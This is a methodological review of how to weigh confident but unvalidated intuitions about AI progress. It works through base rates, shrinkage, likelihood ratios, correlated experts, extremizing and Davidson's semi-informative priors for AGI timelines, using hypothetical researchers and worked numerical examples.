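# How much weight to give confident intuitions about AI that cannot be validated

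## When is a confident intuition about AI unvalidated?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest partly on measurement and partly on judgment. Researchers can measure how well today's systems perform and how much computing power goes into training them. They cannot measure what systems will do in ten years' time, and when they answer such questions they fall back on a sense of the field that comes from years of working in it. That sense points different people in different directions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. They found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very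 different conclusions about timelines and risk. (Language models, the AI systems that generate text, drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND; human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

An intuition is a judgment that feels convincing even though the person making it cannot fully state the reasons for it. Such judgments can still be reliable. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. Researchers then asked them about particular cases and identified the cues (observable features) they were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

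We validate an intuition by checking enough similar judgments against their outcomes to learn how often such judgments are right. The nurses' hunches can be validated because a later test can show whether each one was right. An intuition is unvalidated if nobody has done this kind of check. It may well be true, so treating it as false is as much a mistake as treating it as proven.

A confident intuition about AI is often unvalidated because it concerns a date that has not arrived. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave two other reasons why past long-range forecasts are hard to check. Forecasters often worded their claims too loosely for anyone to judge later, and the information needed to assess them may be private, untrustworthy or no longer available.

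A check of this kind can measure calibration, the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them will happen. Establishing calibration takes many judgments, and calibration is only part of forecasting skill. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that a forecaster who gives every question the average frequency will be well calibrated but have no idea which events will happen.

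### Stable cues and practice with feedback

Most intuitions about AI have no scored track record, so it helps to know where skill could have developed. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and both accepted two conditions for skilled intuition.

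The environment must contain stable cues, which are things a person can observe that are regularly related to what happens next. For example, a burning building probably shows early signs that it is about to collapse. There are probably no usable signs of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on any public information that predicted it. The relationship may be statistical, as in poker, where the cues are stable even though good players lose some hands.

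The person must also have had the chance to learn the cues, through long practice and rapid, clear feedback. Both conditions concern the setting and history of a judgment, so an outsider can look into them without knowing whether the judgment is correct. Meeting them does not guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that baseball scouts gave too much weight to a player's looks, despite ample opportunity to learn.

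How sure an expert feels is a poor test of an intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. He and Klein argue that confidence tends to follow the internal consistency of the information rather than its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another make people very confident.

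Something similar happens to people who work with AI. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, in which experienced software developers worked with and without AI tools. The developers believed that the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. They were wrong about their own work, which should be easier to judge than the state of the world in 2036.

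### Three judgments about AI

An engineer might feel that a training run will fail this week. During a training run, a cluster of processors (GPUs) adjusts a model's internal numbers, often over weeks or months. There is plenty of data on such failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, a little over two a week. This is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable cases. If failures arrive independently and at a steady pace, the base rate alone implies about an 89% chance of at least one in any given week.

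A base rate depends on the reference class, which is the set of comparable cases. The same paper cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 54 a week. An engineer with 504 GPUs who used Meta's weekly figure would expect about 25 times too many failures, though the two clusters' failure rates per GPU are much closer.

Feedback is also quick. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, 78% of them from hardware. Even the numerical errors that were hard to trace took between several hours and several days to investigate.

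Runs also fail because the training itself goes wrong, and the evidence about cues for this is more mixed. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly collapses. The engineer also needs to know how often the same signs appear in runs that turn out fine.

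The likelihood ratio combines the two halves by dividing the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning precedes 80% of failures and appears in 20% of healthy stretches of training. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, which is 4. If one stretch in ten ends in failure, the odds of failure start at 1 to 9, and the warning raises them to 4 to 9. That is a probability of about 31%, so the warning deserves attention, but the run will probably survive.

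The cues look weaker earlier in a run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 11 language models and a range of statistical methods the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The best language model scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves (plots of a model's error as it trains), where 0 means repeating the last observed value and 1 means a perfect forecast. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. This is consistent with the guide, since it is much easier to warn of a failure a few dozen steps ahead than with four fifths of the run to go. The study did not test human engineers directly, but it suggests that an engineer's feeling about what a run will do tonight deserves more trust than one about next month.

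Now suppose the engineer has a strong sense of what AI models will be able to do next year. The engineer can still check this forecast, but only after a year. Ten years in the field allow at most ten rounds of practice at one-year forecasts, and the technology changes between rounds.

The existing checks on forecasts of AI progress have been useful, although they revealed errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021 with superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-run questions. They underestimated progress on two difficult benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems), and forecasters did so again in a follow-up for 2023. Experts underestimated it by more. Forecasters can correct for this error as long as it stays consistent.

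The cues also become less informative over time. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge and one of the two benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading models then clustered in the high 80s, where their scores barely distinguished them. Anyone who had learned to judge progress by MMLU scores had to learn to use another measure.

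Forecasts may also help bring about what they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development and make the forecaster look accurate. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his intuitions come true.

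The last of these judgments is whether advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Informed people's estimates differ widely. Such a catastrophe has never happened, so there is no direct base rate. Nobody has practised on similar cases, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be no one left to check the estimates.

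Even expressing the intuition as a number is difficult. Someone may feel that the risk is "about 1%" without having decided whether that means per year or per century. A steady 1% a year from 2027 to 2100 adds up to about 52% (1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>74</sup>). Tetlock and colleagues point to a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast such risk accumulates.

Judgment over such distances may have some value, although Kahneman and Klein described long-term political forecasting as "simply impossible". Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057 on which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. Specialists averaged 0.097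 and non-specialists 0.092 on which national borders would change, a difference that could easily be chance.

The samples were tiny, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and the researchers chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. The result is still evidence that a long horizon does not rule out skill by itself. But the proliferation specialists had advantages that forecasters of AI catastrophe lack. They could compare countries, and they knew what a weapons programme looks like in its early stages.

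### Researchers A and B

Many important questions about AI concern events between next year and the end of the century. For example, two hypothetical researchers might disagree about whether AI systems will carry out AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2036. Researcher A is 90% sure that they will, and Researcher B is 99% sure that they will not. Both are experienced, but neither has a track record on questions of this kind.

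A and B have real experience, but it may be with tasks other than the one their intuitions are about. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for the common situation in which professionals are skilled at some tasks but not at others that seem closely related. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Similarly, A and B may both be excellent at telling when a training run is in trouble but not at answering long-term questions, on which professionals get feedback that is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman and Klein add that it is hard for anyone, including the professionals themselves, to see where their skill ends.

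The published record offers A and B little help. According to Sarma and colleagues, no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet been resolved in a way that lets anyone score the forecasters, and good calibration on short-run questions may not carry over to AGI forecasts. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Even in 2036, people may dispute the outcome, because the most informative data on how much AI research AI systems do, such as internal productivity figures, belong to the companies that build them, and "no human involvement" will need a much tighter definition.

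A's 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and B's 1% to odds of 1 to 99, so B would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 891 to reach A's view. That is roughly ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if fully automated AI research arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

Waiting for the answer will not settle who has good judgment, either. Suppose B's claims of 99% certainty come true only 90% of the time. B would still most likely be right about 2036. A correct prediction would be weak evidence that B is well calibrated, because it would be only 1.1 times more likely if B's 99% claims came true 99% of the time. A wrong prediction would be stronger evidence of overconfidence, because it is ten times more likely if B is overconfident.

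An official who must decide this year whether to pay for preparations cannot wait until 2036. B sounding surer gives her no reason to side with B, and she has no grounds for declaring either of them wrong. Averaging their estimates gives 45.5%, which has no better record than the two numbers it came from. If she ignores both, she may have very little to base her decision on.

Kahneman and Klein disagree about how much to trust intuition in such cases. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein recommended treating a gut feeling as an important data point and then deliberately evaluating it, while Kahneman said that he would trust intuition less than Klein does when a problem is unique or nearly so. Under either approach, the official still has to work out what probability to put on fully automated AI research by 2036, and what to do in the meantime, when the two people who know most about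 such research disagree this much and nobody has been able to check either of them.

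## How far should an intuition be moved toward a base rate?

The official could start from how often comparable events have happened, and then decide how far A's or B's opinion should move her from that figure. Kahneman and Tversky described a procedure of this kind in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency. It is a form of shrinkage, which moves an estimate toward a base rate or average, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is.

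The procedure corrects the mistake of making a prediction as extreme as the impression behind it. Suppose a novel impresses an editor more than 95% of comparable books have. He will probably predict that its sales will be in the top 5%. But sales also depend on things he can't judge from a manuscript, so the books that impress him most will, on average, sell less well than he predicts. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky reported experiments in which both naive and sophisticated subjects made this mistake.

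### The procedure in five steps

The expert, usually with an analyst's help, begins by choosing a reference class. For a novel, this could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardback novels in general. A broad class gives better statistics, but its members may have little in common with the book. Sometimes a change of units helps. The development costs of two very different products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which those costs exceed their budgets may be comparable.

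Next, the expert finds the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary. Publishers can get these from sales records, but no such records exist for a long-range forecast. Kahneman and Tversky's example of such a forecast was England's share of the world market for personalised urban transport systems in the year 2000. They suggested estimating England's likely share across many advanced technologies, then asking how transport would compare.

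In the third step, the expert makes an intuitive estimate based on the particular case. Say that books in the class sell 4,000 copies on average, and the editor expects this one to sell 12,000.

The expert then judges how predictable such outcomes are. Kahneman and Tversky measure this by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect. Past records are the best source for estimating it. Without records, the analyst can ask the editor how often he would correctly pick which of two novels will sell more. If he says 80% of the time, doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a rough correlation of 0.6. Guessing would be right half the time, which gives 0. Kahneman and Tversky warn that the editor's answer may be too high, because people remember their striking successes and because outcomes look more predictable in hindsight.

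The last step is to correct the editor's estimate. It is 8,000 copies above the average of 4,000, and he keeps 0.6 of that gap, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. He can accept this figure, keep his original estimate or choose a number in between.

An expert might object that the procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that someone with imperfect foresight can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. An official who fears a disaster may tolerate many false alarms, but can prepare for unlikely events without believing they are likely.

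The same reasoning applies to how sure the expert should be. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.4 between predictions and outcomes makes the plausible range for a particular book only 8% narrower than the range for its whole class. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, it typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time.

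### The formula for quantities

Statisticians often write the correction as follows:

corrected estimate = m + w(x − m)

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of error)

Here m is the average of the reference class, x is the expert's estimate, and w is the fraction of the gap between them that remains after the adjustment. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so outcomes with a standard deviation of 12 months have a variance of 144. The variance of true values measures how much real outcomes differ, and the variance of error measures how far the expert's estimates tend to miss. If the expert makes no errors, w is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. If the errors are enormous, w is close to 0 and the expert should give the average. Based on Kahneman and Klein's description, Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates would have warranted a w of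 nearly 0, however sure he felt.

For example, suppose that AI systems took an average of 30 months to master similar benchmarks in the past, with a standard deviation of 12 months. An expert says that a new one will last 6 months. If her errors also have a standard deviation of 12 months, w is 144 / (144 + 144) = 0.5, and the corrected estimate is 30 + 0.5 × (6 − 30) = 18 months. If her errors have a standard deviation of 24 months, w falls to 0.2 and the corrected estimate is about 25 months. The formula assumes that her errors average zero and are unrelated to how long the benchmark actually lasts. If her estimates are always a year too short, a year should be added to them before the formula is applied.

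This w isn't quite the same as the 0.6 in the book example. Kahneman and Tversky assume that the expert's estimates are as spread out as real outcomes, so the share to keep equals the correlation. The variance formula treats each estimate as the true value plus an error, so the estimates are more spread out than the outcomes and the share to keep is the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, an expert would keep 60% of the gap under the first assumption and 36% under the second.

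### The version for yes-or-no events

For a yes-or-no event, the official can treat the fact that A said "90%" as a piece of evidence and multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the report = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

Suppose the base rate for events like fully automated AI research by 2036 is 12% (finding such a figure is a separate problem). Suppose also that people like A say "90%" in 60% of cases where the event happens and in 20% of cases where it does not. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 20 = 3. Multiplying the base-rate odds of 12 to 88 by 3 gives 36 to 88, or a probability of about 29%.

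This is a long way below 90%. To get from 12% to 90%, the official would need a likelihood ratio of 66.

She may not be sure that the ratio is 3. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that A's reports carry no information. In that case, people like A say "90%" in 40% of cases whether or not the event happens. Averaging the two possibilities, she should expect to hear "90%" in 50% of cases where the event happens and 30% of cases where it does not. The ratio falls to 1.67 and the answer to about 18.5%.

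She might have expected 20.5%, halfway between 29% and the 12% base rate. The answer is lower because A's report is also evidence about whether A is informative. At that base rate, an informative A would say "90%" about 25% of the time, and an uninformative A would say it 40% of the time. Hearing "90%" therefore lowers the chance that A is informative from 50% to about 38%.

### How much depends on the reliability figure

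All of these reliability figures are invented, and the official has no record that would provide better ones. Where records were missing, Kahneman and Tversky relied on the expert's own sense of predictability, which is another unvalidated intuition, and they acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. The official can at least check how the answer changes with the figure. In each row below, people like A say "90%" in 60% of cases where the event happens, and the base rate is 12%.

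| How often people like A say "90%" when the event does not happen | Likelihood ratio | Answer if she is sure of this | Answer if there is an even chance that A's reports carry no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 15% |
| 20% | 3 | 29% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 6 | 45% | 21% |
| 5% | 12 | 62% | 23% |
| 1% | 60 | 89% | 25% |

If the official is sure of A's reliability, the formula can give almost any answer between the base rate and A's own figure. People who disagreed about the event would then mostly disagree about the expert instead. If she seriously doubts whether A's reports mean anything, the answer stays close to the base rate. Even if an informative A never gave a false alarm, the answer could not exceed about 25%, because the report could so easily have come from someone who says "90%" regardless.

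That ceiling depends on how often people with uninformative intuitions make such claims. If they said "90%" in only 10% of cases, the ceiling would be about 49%. Confident claims therefore deserve more weight in a field where people rarely make them.

Without waiting for outcomes, the official can count how often people make confident claims. If researchers like A say "90%" about a quarter of comparable events, and only 12% of comparable events happen, then at most 12 out of every 25 such claims can come true, so the answer cannot exceed 48%. This rules out the bottom two rows of the third column, although the official still has to trust the base rate.

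### Opposite reports and shared sources

B said there was a 1% chance. Suppose people like B say this in 20% of cases where the event happens and 60% of cases where it does not, which makes B as reliable as A in the opposite direction. The likelihood ratio is 1/3. If A and B make their errors independently, the official multiplies A's ratio of 3 by 1/3 and gets 1, so the estimate returns to the base rate of 12%. The simple average of their estimates was 45.5%, but it did not take the base rate into account.

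The estimate would change if A and B differed in reliability, but it does not change because B is more confident. If A's report multiplies the odds by 3 and B's divides them by only 1.67, the estimate is about 20%.

Now suppose that B drops out and nine colleagues agree with A. If all ten had reached "90%" independently, the official would multiply the odds by 3 ten times and end up above 99.9%. If all ten had taken the figure from the same widely read forecast, she would have heard one report ten times, and the answer would still be 29%. Most real groups are somewhere in between. A standard formula for the effective number of independent experts is

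effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of experts and r is the average correlation between their errors. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.8. As a rough approximation, the official can raise the ratio of 3 to the power of 1.8, which gives about 7.4 and a probability of about 50%. At that correlation the effective number never reaches 2, so even a thousand experts would not take her above about 55%. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can add tend to be "remarkably low".

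Agreement can mislead when judges make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

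Sorting sentences is a different task from forecasting, and researchers' errors may be more or less correlated than these models' errors. The official can at least look for reasons the experts' errors would be correlated, such as a common employer or reliance on the same few influential papers. She can also ask whether the experts formed their views before or after talking to each other. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which social influence brought people's estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

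### When shrinking is a mistake

The base rate may already contain the expert's evidence. B might say "1%" mainly because predicted technological revolutions rarely arrive on time. If the 12% came from a count of such predictions, B's report adds nothing to it, and dividing the odds by 3 would wrongly lower the answer to about 4%. B's report would also no longer cancel A's, so the official's estimate should be 29% after hearing both. Similarly, if someone picked a reference class of unusually fast-moving technologies because of the same trends that impressed A, A's report should multiply the odds by less than 3.

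The expert may also have already moved the estimate toward the average. To check, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the editor what share of comparable books impressed him more than this one, and what share sold more copies than he predicts for it. If both answers are about 5%, he has turned his impression directly into a sales figure and the correction applies. If 5% impressed him more but 20% sold more, he has already moved toward the average. If his estimate of 8,800 already includes the correction, applying it again would give 6,880, which is too low.

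A's case is harder to check because there is only one prediction. The official can ask A what base rate A started from. If A started at 12% and can list the evidence that raised it to 90%, she should examine that evidence rather than assume that A ignored the base rate. Nobody has established that A is calibrated. If A were calibrated and were her only source, she should just adopt A's 90%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a basic condition for any sound method of combining forecasts.

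Shrinking can also be wrong when several forecasters agree for different reasons. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip, and an expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads on another flip at 2/3. If both report 2/3 after seeing separate flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right answer is 3/4. If they saw the same flip, the right answer is still 2/3, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out.

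Forecasting researchers call this adjustment extremizing, because it makes an average more extreme. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argue that sensible forecasters hold back because they know that they are missing information. If other members of the group have the missing information, the group's average is too cautious. They replace the average p with

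p<sup>a</sup> / (p<sup>a</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>a</sup>)

where an exponent a greater than 1 pushes the result away from 50%. They tested this on 80 two-option questions from a tournament on international events with almost 2,000 forecasters. For people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best exponent was 2.43, which turns an average of 70% into 89%. It improved their Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. The less expert group needed a larger push, with an exponent of 3.08, and improved from 0.196 to 0.139. Baron and colleagues chose the exponents that best fitted these same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

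Nobody can fit an exponent for AI in 2036, because there are no outcomes to fit it to. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* argues that the freedom to choose the exponent is itself a reason to be sceptical of the method. Sometimes the average should also be made less extreme. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were far too confident. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information can also make the average too extreme. In one of their examples, two experts start at 50% on whether a borrower will default. Each then sees the records of two earlier borrowers, one of whom is the same for both experts. One expert reports 75% and the other 50%, an average of 62.5%. The reports imply that the shared borrower defaulted and so did one of the other two, so the right answer is 60%. The average is too high because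 it counts the shared default twice.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that an average of forecasts from close collaborators needs little extremizing, while an average from widely different sources needs a great deal. A dozen researchers at one AI company who all say "90%" are more like close collaborators. If an economist, a chip designer and a machine learning researcher each reached a high figure from different evidence, the official would have more reason to go above their average.

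She would also need to know which way to push the forecast. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses extremizing to argue for low probabilities. It says that an accurate algorithm would turn a 30% forecast from a diverse group into 15% or 10%, and that readers who combine several sceptical essays could end up at 5% or lower. This assumes that the essays rely on different evidence. The paper also pushes the forecast away from 50%, whereas Lichtendahl and colleagues argue for pushing it away from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one because it is further from the base rate. If separate evidence moved two forecasters to 30% each, their combined forecast would be about 57% if both had started at 12%, but about 16% if both had started at 50%.

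## Which base rate applies to AI?

The calculations above used a base rate of 12% for fully automated AI research by 2036. That figure comes from one way of counting past cases. Other proposed ways give estimates from below 1% to above 25%.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the outcome may be common in one and rare in another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use the example of a rodeo where 99% of the crowd entered without paying. The figure was 33% among the Canadians in the crowd and 10% among the former Boy Scouts. Alfred was the only person there who was both, so looking at the narrower class of Canadian former Boy Scouts doesn't help us estimate whether he paid.

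Data can resolve such conflicts when there are many predictions to check. If two statistical models disagree about which patients will have to return to hospital, the hospital can see what happens to those patients and correct whichever model did worse. An engineer who predicts failures on a training cluster could do the same. But the official has only one event to predict, and Roth and Tolbert argue that statistics alone cannot pick the reference class in that case. She also cannot avoid the problem by calling her probability a personal opinion. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that subjective probabilities face a version of it too.

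### What people compare AI with

An obvious reference class is past predictions about AI. Every prediction that AI research would run without people by some date now past has failed, a success rate of 0%. But predictions of any new event have the same record until it first happens. The failures also aren't independent. Forecasts for 1980 and 2000 both failed because the same event had not occurred, so counting them separately overstates the evidence.

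The base rate is more encouraging if AI is compared with other ambitious technical goals. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, lists 11 major scientific and technological efforts that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. AI research began in 1956 and would reach that age in 2031. Davidson warns that the list has a selection bias because it contains only successes.

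The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with earlier jumps in growth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Hanson also counts the arrival of animal brains and of humans as the start of new growth modes. From these he extrapolates to an economy that doubles every one to two weeks, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reports in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Three jumps cannot support such a precise figure. By Hanson's dates, growth sped up about 150-fold with humans, 270-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives 3 to 14 weeks. The jumps are also little guide to when the next one would come, since the gaps between them ranged from about 6,000 years to more than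 500 million.

Other people point to species that died out after a more capable one arrived. This comparison concerns what advanced AI would do to humanity, so it does not help with A's claim, which is about whether AI will reach a certain level by 2036. Getting a rate from it would require a list of the species that have lived alongside humans. The list would include the dodo, but also rats and cattle, which are very numerous.

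### Seventy years without success

The 12% comes from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1) / (N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two extra days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

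For AI, the usual starting point is 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched the field. Seventy years have passed without fully automated AI research, so the chance of another year without it is 71/72. Each further year without it makes the next slightly more likely to be the same, and the chance of ten more is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

That leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for success by the end of 2036.

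The rule assumes that success in the first year of trying was as likely as not. By the same arithmetic, researchers in 1956 would have had a 91% chance of success within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower chance for the first year. If it is 1/N, then after n years of failure the chance for the following year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within ten more years is

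10 / (N + n + 9)

With N = 2 and n = 70, this again gives Laplace's 10/81. With a first-year chance of 1/300, it gives 10/379, or about 2.6%. If the official started from 2.6%, A's report, with its likelihood ratio of 3, would raise her estimate to about 7.5%, rather than the earlier 29%.

The seventy years do help her choose between those two starting points. If the first-year chance was 1/2, the probability of seventy failures in a row was only 1/71. If it was 1/300, the probability was 299/369, or 81%, which is about 57 times higher, so the 12% forecast is hard to defend. But the record barely helps her choose between lower starting points. Seventy failures had a 59% probability with a first-year chance of 1/100 and a 93% probability with 1/1000, a ratio of only 1.6. The forecasts for the next ten years are 5.6% and 0.9%. Someone who thought these two starting points equally plausible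 in 1956 should now favour 1/1000 by about 61 to 39, but the forecasts still differ sixfold. Choosing between them depends mainly on a judgment about how hard the problem looked before anyone had tried it.

The choice of starting year is also a judgment. Someone might say that serious attempts began only around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Laplace's rule then gives 27%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, moving the start to 2000 raises the estimate only from 2.6% to 3.0%, because a person who expected a long wait learns little from a few extra decades of failure.

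### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson developed this method for AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He called the results semi-informative priors. A prior is a probability held before looking at further evidence, and these priors use a little information: how long people have been trying, how much effort they have put in, and how hard comparable projects have been.

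He used four reference classes to choose the first-year chance. The last column below shows the result of the formula above for each of his figures after seventy years without success.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance within ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative), 1/50 (optimistic), at least 1/3000 | 2.6%, 7.8%, at least 0.3% |
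| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |

The limit for technologies under way in 2020 comes from a consistency check. Davidson supposed that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expected fewer than one to succeed every twenty years. Giving each of the ten a high chance of success would imply far more breakthroughs than he expected.

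The mathematical conjectures have the best data, because researchers had already measured how long such problems stay unsolved. Davidson considered them the least informative of the four, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He thought ambitious technologies were the most relevant class, but the list of cases is short and he had to adjust for its bias towards successes. He described all four arguments as fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

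He then asked what should count as one attempt. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he measured attempts in calendar years, 8% when he used the work of AI researchers, and 15% when he used the computing power spent on developing AI systems. The last two estimates were higher because research and computing power were growing quickly, so he expected the next few years to add a lot compared with all the effort so far. Combining these versions gave him about 8%, and other plausible choices gave results from 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition, including a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible.

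The report dates from March 2021, and the only result from the field that it uses is that AGI did not exist by the end of 2020. In the calendar-year version, with a first-year chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% at the end of 2020 and is 2.6% after six more years without AGI. Almost all of the fall comes from having fewer years left. AI systems improved enormously in those six years, but the method uses only the fact that AGI has not arrived. Davidson listed this among the framework's weaknesses and presented its output as a starting point that other evidence could change.

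Davidson's model treats research as a series of attempts. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from the research organisation Epoch AI, objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial", so its probability means nothing. Davidson had tested a related worry by building models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models the yearly chance of success started much lower, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model. This offers some reassurance about the mathematics but does not justify the 1/300 figure.

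Davidson's estimate is also for AGI, while the official is asking about fully automated AI research. That probably requires less than AGI in Davidson's sense, so it should be somewhat more likely. She can't use his method to work out how much more likely, because his judgments about broad classes would hardly change if the definition shifted a little.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters often call a prediction from a reference class the outside view, and a prediction from the details of the case the inside view. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI has an outside view in a 2005 mailing-list exchange, which Hanson (2005) continued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Yudkowsky wrote in the exchange that no past situation was similar enough. He thought an outside view meant looking up what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing. People who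 pick a reference class after framing the question, and perhaps with an answer already in mind, will tend to pick one that suits them.

Hanson replied by proposing a reference class of events that someone predicted while claiming that nothing like them had ever happened. Researchers could count how many of these events occurred and how long they took, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had that count. Yudkowsky thought the choice of class was biased, and asked why Hanson had not chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson accepted that selecting data for the answer it gives can bias the result, but he still thought that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

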